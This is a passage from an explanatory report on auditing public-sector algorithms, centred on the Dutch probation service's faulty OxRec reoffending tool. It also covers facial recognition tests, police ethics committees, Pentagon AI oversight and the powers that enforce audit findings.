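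Evaluators who work at a company every day can learn how its systems fit together, see problems before a release and notice when a document doesn't match what the engineers are doing. Three visitors can't do that in six days. But evaluators who work there every day may come to see things as the company does, which is partly why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates the inspectors it stations at power plants. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who have more independence but see less.

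For government systems, evaluators at the developer could divide the work with the government office's own audit body. If a benefits office uses a general-purpose model, the evaluators could confirm which version it is using, what changed in the last update and which faults the developer already knows about, and pass this to the audit body. The audit body would still have to go to the office to examine the instructions it gives the model, the letters it sends and what officials do with the summaries, because the evaluators would not see these.

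## Carrying out the audit: the Dutch probation service and other worked cases

Some models are public. The developers of OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, published its formula and weights in scientific journals. But the probation service's software had calculated the formula wrongly since 2018, and nobody noticed until government inspectors read the code in 2025.

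### The steps of an audit and the published frameworks

Most audits of an AI system go through seven steps, though auditors often return to an earlier one when a result surprises them:

1. Fix the question and the criteria, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results.
2. Collect documents, including the design, the code, earlier tests and the instructions to staff.
3. Reproduce the model from its specification and check whether the live system gives the same answers.
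4. Test the model on real or invented cases to measure errors and differences between groups.
5. Watch staff use the output, because they may ignore a good score or defer to a bad one.
6. Put the findings to the agency, so that it can correct mistakes and stop any harm that is still going on.
7. Publish the findings, the method and the agency's reply.

Auditors seldom have to write their criteria from scratch. The Netherlands Court of Audit and the GAO in the United States both published frameworks in 2021. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. Two other Dutch bodies have narrower frameworks. The Justice and Security Inspectorate, which oversees prisons, police and probation, issued one in 2025, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has had one for risk profiling since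 2021.

| Framework | Main headings | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Governance, data and model, privacy, IT controls, ethics | Checking whether an agency controls known risks |
| GAO | Governance, data, performance, monitoring | Systems that may get worse after launch |
| Five audit offices | Project management, data, model development, use, evaluation | Retracing how a team built a machine learning model |
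| Justice and Security Inspectorate | Human control, technical robustness, privacy and data, transparency, non-discrimination, governance | Tools that advise an official |
| Institute for Human Rights | Discrimination in risk profiling | Deciding whether an agency may use a particular variable |

Only the Inspectorate's framework has a separate heading for human control, and only the Court of Audit's has one for IT controls. An auditor of a benefits system would probably want to cover both. The frameworks mostly list things to ask about, and the auditor still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

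### The question and the documents

Three organisations carry out probation work in the Netherlands and advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders. A probation officer first works through a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, debts and addiction. The officer then completes OxRec, which uses 13 characteristics to estimate the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

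The inquiry, reported in the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), ran from January to October 2025 and was the Inspectorate's first into algorithms. The inspectors' main question was whether the probation service used algorithms responsibly. To answer it, they examined which algorithms the service used, whether these met the standards for government, how they could affect vulnerable people, and how ready the service was for the EU's AI Act.

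The probation service listed seven algorithms. The inspectors concentrated on the four that predict reoffending, because officers have to use them and the results reach the courts. One was OxRec. The other three, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, apply only to men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors set aside the remaining algorithms, which match offenders to community service, match them to care providers or screen for a mild intellectual disability.

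The inspectors read scientific studies, policy papers, training material, the software's design and its source code. They interviewed directors, privacy officers, IT staff and probation officers. They also spoke to the data protection authority, the Institute for Human Rights and Gijs van Dijck, a law professor who had criticised OxRec in 2020. Their review went much deeper than the UK regulator's police audits, which looked mainly at governance.

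### Three defects in the software

OxRec is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a score, and a formula turns the total into a probability. For violent reoffending, misusing drugs adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. In a model of this type, that subtraction makes a woman's predicted rate of reoffending about a quarter of an otherwise identical man's.

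The inspectors compared the code with the published formulas and weights and found three defects:

- The software had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not. Detainees' scores came out too low and everyone else's too high.
- It treated people detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. By luck, the swap then gave them the formula they should have had.
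- For reoffending of any kind, it used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571, which made the risk too low.

The wrong weight changes predictions only slightly, but that can put someone near a boundary in a different risk category. It lowers a drug user's predicted rate of reoffending by about 6%, so someone with a correct probability of 51% would get about 49% and move from high risk to medium.

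The version history, the code and the design documents showed that all three defects dated from the launch in 2018. OxRec's developers had tested the formula on Dutch data before the launch, but not the software that the probation service would use. The service had too few software tests of its own to catch the mistake. Calculating scores by hand for a dozen invented offenders and comparing them with the system's results would probably have exposed the swap in an afternoon.

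Officers could hardly have noticed, because their screens showed the percentage but not the weights used to calculate it. A defence lawyer who knew the client's 13 answers could in principle have recalculated the percentage, since the formula was published and the percentage appeared in the reports that went to court, but nobody was responsible for making that check.

### What the 21% means

To estimate the effect of the defects, the inspectors generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it, and compared the resulting risk categories.

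| Category given by the software | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| The intended one | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The swap therefore moved about 21% of combinations into a different category for reoffending of any kind, and about 6% for violent reoffending. The effect was smaller for violent reoffending because the two swapped formulas give more similar results for violent offences. The percentage itself was always at least slightly wrong. For reoffending of any kind, it was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

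These figures are shares of possible combinations, not of people, so a very rare type of offender counts as much as a common one. Three of OxRec's four categories for time in detention are terms of six months or more, so such terms make up three-quarters of the combinations. They are probably much less common among the people probation officers assess, who include suspects awaiting trial. The swap lowered the scores of long-term detainees and raised those of people who had never been detained, so the simulation may well exaggerate how often real scores were too low.

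This matters because people in the public debate assumed that the errors had mostly favoured offenders. One member of parliament asked how many violent criminals had been released early because of them. The Inspectorate's press release, which PrivacyWeb's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reproduces, added to the confusion by stating that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations, although the simulation cannot support any figure for recommendations.

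The 21% reflects the three software defects and the omission of two characteristics that the original OxRec used, severe mental illness and migration background. The Dutch version treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk for people with psychosis. It also gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The probation service left this characteristic out to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. Part of the 21% therefore comes from comparing the Dutch version with one that the service could not lawfully have used. The inspectors could have separated the causes by rerunning the simulation with one fault corrected at a time.

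Even the intended version may predict poorly. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, while the probation service applies it to Dutch people who may never have been in prison. When the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated their risk. In response, they lowered everyone's result by the same factor but did not recalculate the weights.

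They also measured how well OxRec ranks people. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The Dutch version also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 characteristics. For example, it counts volunteers and people who look after their children as employed.

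The inspectors pointed out that the probation service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. An auditor could run the original answers in that data through the correct formula to count the people affected. The Inspectorate did not make this count, which would be the most useful next step.

### Missing assessments and two disputed variables

EU data protection law requires an impact assessment for tools that profile people in this way. The probation service had done one for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms, and the service had done none for the four individual tools. It had not assessed the tools' effect on human rights either. An impact assessment would probably not have revealed the swapped formulas, but the service would have had to deal with a criticism it had known about for five years.

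Van Dijck had argued in 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the score reflected social and economic status. Neither explained why a neighbourhood could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

The Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use such a variable only if it can show, among other things, that the variable substantially improves the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had never compared OxRec with a version that lacked the two variables. It had also argued that the neighbourhood score changed the results by only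 0 to 2% on average, which makes it hard to claim that the tool needs the score.

On this basis the Inspectorate called the current use of OxRec prohibited. It found that the probation service had failed to justify the variables, but it had not measured whether people with a migration background received higher scores than others who were equally likely to reoffend. The missing justification is enough to require action because the agency has to provide it. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid said more cautiously that the variables might lead to indirect discrimination and that the probation service would investigate.

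The inspectors found no software errors in the three tools for sexual offences and saw a lower risk of discrimination. But the developers had built them mainly on North American data, and nobody seems to have tested two of them on Dutch offenders.

### How probation officers used the score

Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and their training material described it as a supplement to their own judgement. However, a training podcast compared an officer's unaided judgement to tossing a coin. It suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was within a point or two of the boundary and adjust. Officers who followed this advice were relying on small differences in a score that could be wrong by five points or more.

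The software also showed officers the OxRec result immediately before they entered their own conclusion. The inspectors warned that people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Officers said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and sometimes let it settle doubtful cases, though some stressed they still had to give full reasons. The inspectors interviewed only five officers who used the tool, too few to show how common these views were.

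In 78% of cases the officer's conclusion matched OxRec's. This figure is hard to interpret, because an officer may agree with the tool after careful thought or just copy it. Officers may also have disagreed with the tool when it was right. A better test would give two groups of officers the same files, show the score to only one group and compare their conclusions.

### What the inquiry left out

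The Inspectorate did not examine how OxRec affected the probation service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. It found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, but a mention does not show that the estimate changed the sentence. The inquiry established that the tool was faulty and that officers relied on it, but not that anyone went to prison or was released early because of it.

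State secretary Van Bruggen told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the effect on past advice was impossible to establish, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. Although this is true of a single case, researchers can often estimate an effect across thousands of cases without knowing what any one officer was thinking. Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reports that the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, recommends such statistical methods. The bureau warns that good predictions do not guarantee better results for society, and says an evaluation should cover the algorithm, the human decisions and the measures that follow.

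For OxRec, researchers could compare people who scored just below 50% with people who scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the label "medium" or "high", so if the advice became markedly stricter at the boundary, the label was probably the reason. Researchers could also compare advice from before and after the probation service corrected the formulas.

### From the warning to the suspension

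The Inspectorate warned the boards of the three probation organisations in July 2025, while the inquiry was still under way. It was right not to wait for the finished report, because the fault was affecting court cases every day. The boards began to correct the software and commissioned the missing impact assessment. The probation service fixed the swapped formulas that autumn.

OxRec stayed in use until the probation service suspended it on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's final report became public. The Inspectorate had delivered the report in December. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* (2025), last changed on 15 December, still listed the tool as in use and left the impact assessment field empty. At the earlier rate of use, officers would have completed about 3,600 assessments a month until the suspension, though those after the autumn repair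 no longer contained the worst error.

Van Bruggen said that the probation service could not responsibly have suspended the tool earlier, because many officers had to learn new working arrangements. Taking away a tool that is part of every assessment can make advice less consistent. But the new arrangement was fairly simple. Officers kept using the questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague checked the result. The service could probably have introduced this sooner, and it could have told judges within days that the scores contained a known error.

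In its report, the Inspectorate called it logical to repair OxRec's defects as soon as possible and to suspend the tool if that took too long. It said it had not studied how a suspension would affect the probation service, which expected serious disruption. In its press release, the Inspectorate was firmer and said the service had to either repair or suspend OxRec quickly.

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note to the state secretary, acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. It also stated the aim of bringing OxRec back once the improvements were complete. The probation service promised to verify all the software first, and the state secretary expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

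### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The probation service and the Inspectorate disagreed about whether the AI Act covers OxRec. The service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that under the Act's definition an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is optional.

The definition does require a system to "infer" how to produce its output, and it is harder to decide whether OxRec meets this requirement. The Inspectorate said OxRec does, because a computer derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners for whom it was known whether they had reoffended. It did not regard the three tools for sexual offences as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

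*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds the argument about OxRec plausible but not conclusive. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The researchers choose which characteristics to include and how they combine, and the computer calculates only the weights. A neural network also finds combinations by itself, for example that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. One could therefore reserve the term AI for models that find such combinations themselves.

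However, computer scientists routinely describe equally simple methods, such as those in spam filters, as machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the label depends partly on the discipline and the purpose. OxRec's purpose is to predict what individuals will do, and the Act lists predictions as a typical output of AI. The European Commission's guidelines also support a broad reading, but they are not binding.

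Bijlsma and colleagues are less convinced by the Inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and the other three tools, which also rest on statistical research. The Act's exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for simple software such as a database filter. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle how broadly to read the Act. The researchers do not propose a solution, because a broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics that reaches far into schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude tools that affect whether someone goes to prison.

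If OxRec is AI, how officers use it also affects its legality. The Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling a person. The Inspectorate considered OxRec high-risk rather than banned because an officer makes the final assessment. That reasoning weakens the more often officers simply adopt the score.

The dispute over whether OxRec was AI mattered little for the audit. Even if it was, as an existing system it would not have to meet most of the Act's requirements until August 2030. Data protection law required an impact assessment either way, and the swapped formulas were wrong either way. Auditors should therefore choose criteria that apply whether or not a system counts as AI.

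### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Two competent tests of the same product can give very different results. Essex Police, in England, used live facial recognition software from Corsight. Biometric Update reported two evaluations that appeared in March 2026. Both give the detection rate, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they pass the camera.

| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
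|---|---|---|
| Test material | The dataset from its earlier test of another company's software | Paid actors |
| Score needed for an alert | 55 | 55 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 50.7% |
| False alerts | About 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 people on the watchlist | Extremely rare |

If 20 wanted people walked past, the police would expect to find about 18 of them by the laboratory's figure and 10 by Cambridge's. Both tests required the same score for an alert, so the required score does not explain the gap unless the tests used versions of the software that score faces differently.

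The results most likely differ because the tests measured different things. The laboratory used the same material and method as for a rival product, which is the best way to compare software. The Cambridge researchers tested the system that Essex Police used, so their result also depended on factors such as the cameras, the light and the photographs on the watchlist. Several of these probably differed at once, and neither figure shows which mattered most. An auditor could narrow down the cause by running the recordings of the actors through the laboratory's copy of the software. A result near 50% would suggest that the images were harder to recognise, while one near 89% would suggest that the software's version or settings explained the gap.

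The tests also differed on fairness. In the laboratory's test, the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was more likely to recognise men and Black people. That would make a wanted Black person more likely to be stopped than a wanted white person. This finding does not show that innocent Black people face more false alerts, which were probably too rare in the experiment to compare between groups.

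Essex Police had earlier made the simpler mistake of relying on a test of a different company's software. In its impact assessment, it planned to require a score of at least 0.6 for an alert, to keep false alerts equally rare in every group. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. An auditor should therefore check that every test an agency cites covers the product, version and settings the agency uses.

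The Cambridge figure is more relevant to a police force deciding whether to use the cameras, because it is closer to what officers would experience. The laboratory's figure is better for choosing between vendors.

### The iTrechter audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit took a broader and shallower approach to iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to analyse data from sensors such as number plate cameras. The software compares passing vehicles with profiles of criminal behaviour and reports a "hit" when a vehicle matches a profile. The Court examined how one team uses it on motorways. Officers decide which hits to follow up and need further signs of suspicious behaviour before they can use their police powers.

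The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published the findings in its annual report on the justice ministry, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026). The auditors checked whether the police had limited each of 48 risks drawn from every heading of the 2021 framework except ethics.

The police had done so fully or in part for most of the risks. A public prosecutor must approve every profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so mistakes are corrected quickly. OxRec had no comparable routine, and its errors lasted more than seven years.

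The Court also found serious gaps:

- The police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires.
- For some profiles, they had not properly explained why they needed the data.
- The form for requesting a profile did not ask about indirect discrimination.
- The software was so old and fragile that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.
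- The police could not fully show that all the IT systems behind iTrechter were secure.

The police also did not record what the hits led to, so nobody could say how many hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had uncovered a crime. The Court warned that a profile can lead officers to stop innocent people, and that some groups may face more checks because their ordinary behaviour resembles the profile. The police try to adjust a profile when they notice this, but they may miss it without records.

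An audit based on a list of risks works well for finding a missing assessment or an outdated system, and it lets a small team check a wide range of issues. It is less likely to find an error like the swapped formulas in OxRec, which somebody found by comparing the code with the specification line by line. For iTrechter, the more urgent task is to record the outcome of every hit, including the stops that found nothing. The next auditor could then calculate how often each profile is wrong and whom it affects.

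## Investigating ethical violations that break no clear law

The Netherlands Court of Audit left ethics out when it examined iTrechter, although its own framework has a heading for ethics. An auditor can easily show that an impact assessment is missing, but it is much harder to show that an agency has breached "fairness" when nobody has said what fairness requires of the agency.

A system can comply with the law and still treat people badly. A tax office might mostly check small traders because its model cannot analyze large firms' accounts. A benefits office might make a dying man describe his illness to an automated phone line every month. A city might install microphones in a park to detect shouting, and store nothing that identifies anyone. The first is arguably unfair, the second degrading and the third needlessly intrusive, but none clearly breaks a rule.

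Auditors should check the law first, because many ethical complaints turn out to have a legal basis. The citizenship indicator in the Dutch childcare benefits model, for example, was both unfair and illegal. Agencies usually have principles for the remaining complaints, but EUROSAI found in its parallel audit that agencies often have no consistent tests of whether anyone follows them.

### From a principle to a test

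Human oversight is a good principle to start with, because almost every agency promises it. The promise that "a human makes the final decision" is hard to break, since an official who clicks "approve" 400 times a day still keeps it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how long an official should spend on each file.

To turn the principle into a criterion, an auditor can begin with the harm it is supposed to prevent, which is that a wrong output passes straight through to the person affected. Preventing this takes an official who is allowed to overrule the system, has the time and information to notice a mistake, and does in fact notice. An auditor can measure each of these. The limits in the table are only examples:

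| Requirement | What the auditor measures | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can change the outcome, and what they must do first | Staff need a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree |
| Time | Minutes between opening a file and deciding, from the logs | More than 10% of decisions took under half the time that a careful reading takes |
| Information | What the screen shows about the reasons, the age of the data and known errors | Staff cannot see the facts behind the output |
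| Use | How often staff overrule the system | None, but a very low rate calls for the next test |
| Effect | The share of planted errors that staff catch | Under 80% |

The overrule rate is the easiest figure to get and to misread. If staff overrule 20 of 1,000 recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped paying attention. If later checks show that 200 of the recommendations were wrong, staff caught at most 20 of them, or 10%.

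Planting errors gives a clearer answer. The auditor mixes 50 files with wrong recommendations into ordinary files in a test copy of the system, where no claimant can be hurt. If staff catch 10, the detection rate is 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%. The whole range is far below 80%, so the small sample hardly matters. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which files contain the planted errors.

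The agency's own promises are one basis for the limits, but a better one is how well officials do the same work without the system. If unaided officials catch 85% of the errors in similar files, those who use the system should not do much worse. The overrule rate should never become a target, because managers could meet it by telling staff to disagree with the system now and then.

The GAO has done something similar with its own framework, turning "be accountable" into specific practices that a department can fail to meet. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the GAO checked AI at the Department of Homeland Security against 11 practices. The department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which were to document where the data came from and to assess its reliability.

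An auditor can test whether an intrusion is justified by comparing a system's results with and without the intrusive data. If a fraud model finds 310 false claims with access to everyone's bank transactions and 300 without it, the agency has to explain why ten more cases justify the intrusion. The Dutch inspectors used much the same reasoning against OxRec's neighbourhood and income variables. Degrading treatment is harder to measure. An auditor can interview claimants and count how many abandon their claims partway through, but someone still has to judge whether the treatment is acceptable.

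### Who can act when no law is broken

Ombudsmen apply the oldest standard of this kind, maladministration. The European Ombudsman has long defined it as a public body's failure to follow a rule or principle that binds it. The Dutch National Ombudsman asks whether an agency behaved "properly", which is separate from whether it behaved lawfully. The British Parliamentary Ombudsman expects departments to act fairly and proportionately, but may not question the merits of a decision made without maladministration. It could therefore criticise a benefits office for ignoring evidence that its automated phone line distresses dying people, but probably not for choosing an automated line in the first place.

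Equality and human rights bodies stay closer to the law. They can ask an agency to justify a neutral rule that hurts a protected group, and in Britain public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. This is a useful model for auditors, because it is much easier to establish whether an agency looked for a problem than whether it was fair. But an equality body could do nothing for the small traders, who are not a protected group.

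An advisory ethics committee can ask the broadest question, whether a system should exist at all, before anyone has built it, but the committee has the least power to act on the answer.

### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

The best-known committee of this kind in British policing advises West Midlands Police. *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019) set it up to give the chief constable and the elected commissioner independent advice on the work of the force's data laboratory.

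Its members come from universities, industry, the public and voluntary sectors, and policing. They have met at least quarterly since 2019, and the commissioner's office publishes the papers and minutes, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee's influence based partly on 26 interviews. The chair, Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University, also presented the findings of an evaluation of the committee in *Bridging the gap*, so the committee's good reputation rests partly on insiders' accounts.

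The committee, now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, has changed some projects. Its 2024/25 annual report describes a chatbot that answers calls to the police's non-emergency number. Members worried that callers would not realise they were talking to a machine, and that it would not cope with language difficulties or real emergencies. The force now tells callers that they are talking to a chatbot and lets them speak to a person instead.

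Other objections had less clear results. The panel wanted software that searches video footage for objects to be limited to serious crimes. It reports that its concerns contributed to the policy on using the software but does not say whether the force accepted that limit. The panel also had doubts about an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases will go on to commit or suffer serious crime, because the model might produce many false alarms and miss many cases. It asked the developers to bring the model back after further work.

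The committee's firmest objection came in 2020. Developers of a tool to predict gun and knife violence had found a coding error that made it look far more accurate than it was, and the committee unanimously refused to support further development in that form. The project stopped, but this doesn't show that the committee can stop a tool that the police want, because this one was already known not to work.

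Members also depend on what the police tell them. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023) record that when a member asked in February 2023 which data about staff a project would use, the presenter replied that it would come from as many places as possible. An auditor would have asked for a list of the data. An assistant chief constable attended in May 2023, but by March 2024 the chair was asking whether a senior officer would come to future meetings, according to the Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024). The government has since announced that it will abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so the committee will also need another body to run it.

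### The Pentagon's ethical principles

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them requires staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which would be hard to breach. The department later added six priorities and, in 2022, a plan with 64 lines of work.

In October 2026 the GAO reported to Congress on how the department was putting these principles into practice. It examined the department's guidance, the work to implement it and the arrangements for oversight. It also surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

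- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or had started to.
- Four had not identified the operational risks of the system.
- Four said that none of the requirements for the system matched the department's priorities for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs.

Ten systems are too few to represent a department that counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The findings about the department's central coordination are firmer. The coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished in April 2026. The Air Force also complained that vendors' models lacked transparency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

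The GAO recommended that the department deal with the staff shortage and define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets. The department agreed to both recommendations. The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

The GAO reviewed governance and did not test any models. The department could follow both recommendations and still deploy a target recognition system that mistakes buses for trucks. The GAO answered the question Congress had asked, but its report does not establish whether the systems are safe.

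The department has also changed what the principle means. Its January 2026 strategy says that responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This comes close to treating every lawful use as responsible, in which case the principle adds nothing to the law. An auditor who relies on an agency's own principles should therefore record which version applied when the agency approved the system.

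### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, though other counts differ. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, so the attack may well have broken the law. The part AI played is a separate question that remains publicly unsettled.

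US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and suggests targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that it was among Maven's recommended targets. They also said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

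Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Iran accuses the United States of using both Maven and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in its military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), although members of Congress had been demanding them since at least July.

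These accounts could both be true, since a person may have made the decision and also relied too much on the software. To find out, an investigator would need the records that the oversight test calls for, showing who reviewed the target, for how long, what they could see and how often they rejected Maven's suggestions. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and may have done some of the work earlier.

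If the record was out of date, a reviewer who spent an hour with it could still have approved the strike, unless the screen showed how old the information was or someone compared it with a recent image. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian casualties, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

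### Should ethics bodies have binding powers?

A chief constable can buy a tool even if an advisory committee objects. Supporters of binding powers can point to medicine, where a clinical trial may not begin until an ethics committee has approved it. Those committees also apply broad principles, such as whether the likely benefits justify the risks to patients, and their power to block trials has not stopped medical research.

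The usual reply is that a sanction needs a rule people could have known in advance. If a committee could fine a benefits office for "unfairness", the office could not tell beforehand whether its system was allowed, and a committee with different members might decide the other way. There is also a democratic objection, since appointed committee members would overrule a commissioner or minister who has to answer to voters or parliament.

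This is a good argument against fines but a weaker one against delay. Refusing to approve a trial punishes nobody. An ethics committee could likewise have the power to delay a new system for, say, three months while the agency answers its objections in writing. The elected official could still go ahead, but would have to say so publicly and give reasons. Delay can also do harm. The West Midlands panel credits the chatbot with helping the force become one of the best in the country at answering calls, and a long delay would have kept callers waiting. A fixed deadline limits that harm. The power also suits new systems better than ones that thousands of people already rely on.

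Sanctions become fair once someone has turned the principle into a published criterion and given agencies time to meet it. A legislature or regulator should adopt the criterion, so that the committee does not both write the rule and judge the breach. The committee's past objections are a good source of such rules. For example, the West Midlands panel had to persuade the police to tell callers they were talking to a machine. In the EU, the AI Act now requires chatbots to make this clear unless it is already obvious.

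## Making the findings count: orders, publication and follow-up

Once an auditor has shown that a system breaks a rule, somebody has to make the agency fix it. Most audit bodies have only some of the means to do so:

| What can follow an audit | Who usually holds the power | What the agency must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Almost any audit body | Nothing | Outsiders can't tell whether the agency followed it |
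| Published recommendations | Ombudsmen, audit offices, inspectorates | Usually nothing, though most agencies reply | The agency can refuse |
| Duty to respond to parliament | Parliament, often after an audit office's report | Explain by a deadline what it has done | The governing party may not press for more |
| Order to correct | Data protection and market surveillance authorities | Fix the breach by a deadline | The agency can appeal, and someone has to check the fix |
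| Ban on using the data or system | Data protection and market surveillance authorities | Stop | It can interrupt a service |
| Fine | The same authorities, where national law allows | Pay | Taxpayers bear the cost |
| Redress | Courts, sometimes the government itself | Refund or compensate people | It often comes years later |

An agency with a duty to respond must answer a recommendation but doesn't have to accept it. In the United States, for example, an agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about a recommendation from the GAO. Data protection authorities in the EU have the widest range of powers, from a reprimand to a permanent ban, but they can't award compensation, which people have to seek in court.

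### Fines on public bodies

The GDPR lets each country decide whether its data protection authority may fine public bodies, and the AI Act leaves countries a similar choice. The rules for data protection vary widely:

| Where | Fines on public bodies for breaches of data protection law |
|---|---|
| Germany, Austria | None for public authorities |
| France | None for the state; possible for municipalities |
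| Sweden | Up to 10 million kronor, or about €0.9 million |
| Ireland | Up to €1 million, unless the body competes with private firms |
| Netherlands | Allowed, as in the childcare benefits case |
| EU institutions | Only for disobeying an order of the EDPS; up to €50,000 per breach and €500,000 a year |

The AI Act sets higher limits on fines for the EU institutions, up to €1.5 million for a banned practice. In the UK, the ICO can fine public bodies but since 2022 has mostly issued reprimands.

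The argument for limiting fines on public bodies is that a fine on a ministry moves money from one public budget to another, and a fine on a hospital or a town may leave less for the people it serves. Fines also attract publicity and show officials how seriously the regulator takes a breach, but a published reprimand can do some of that. A regulator that can issue neither fines nor orders can do little more than give its opinion. Of the two powers, orders seem more important, because they can change what happens to the next claimant.

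### Robodebt and the Australian Ombudsman

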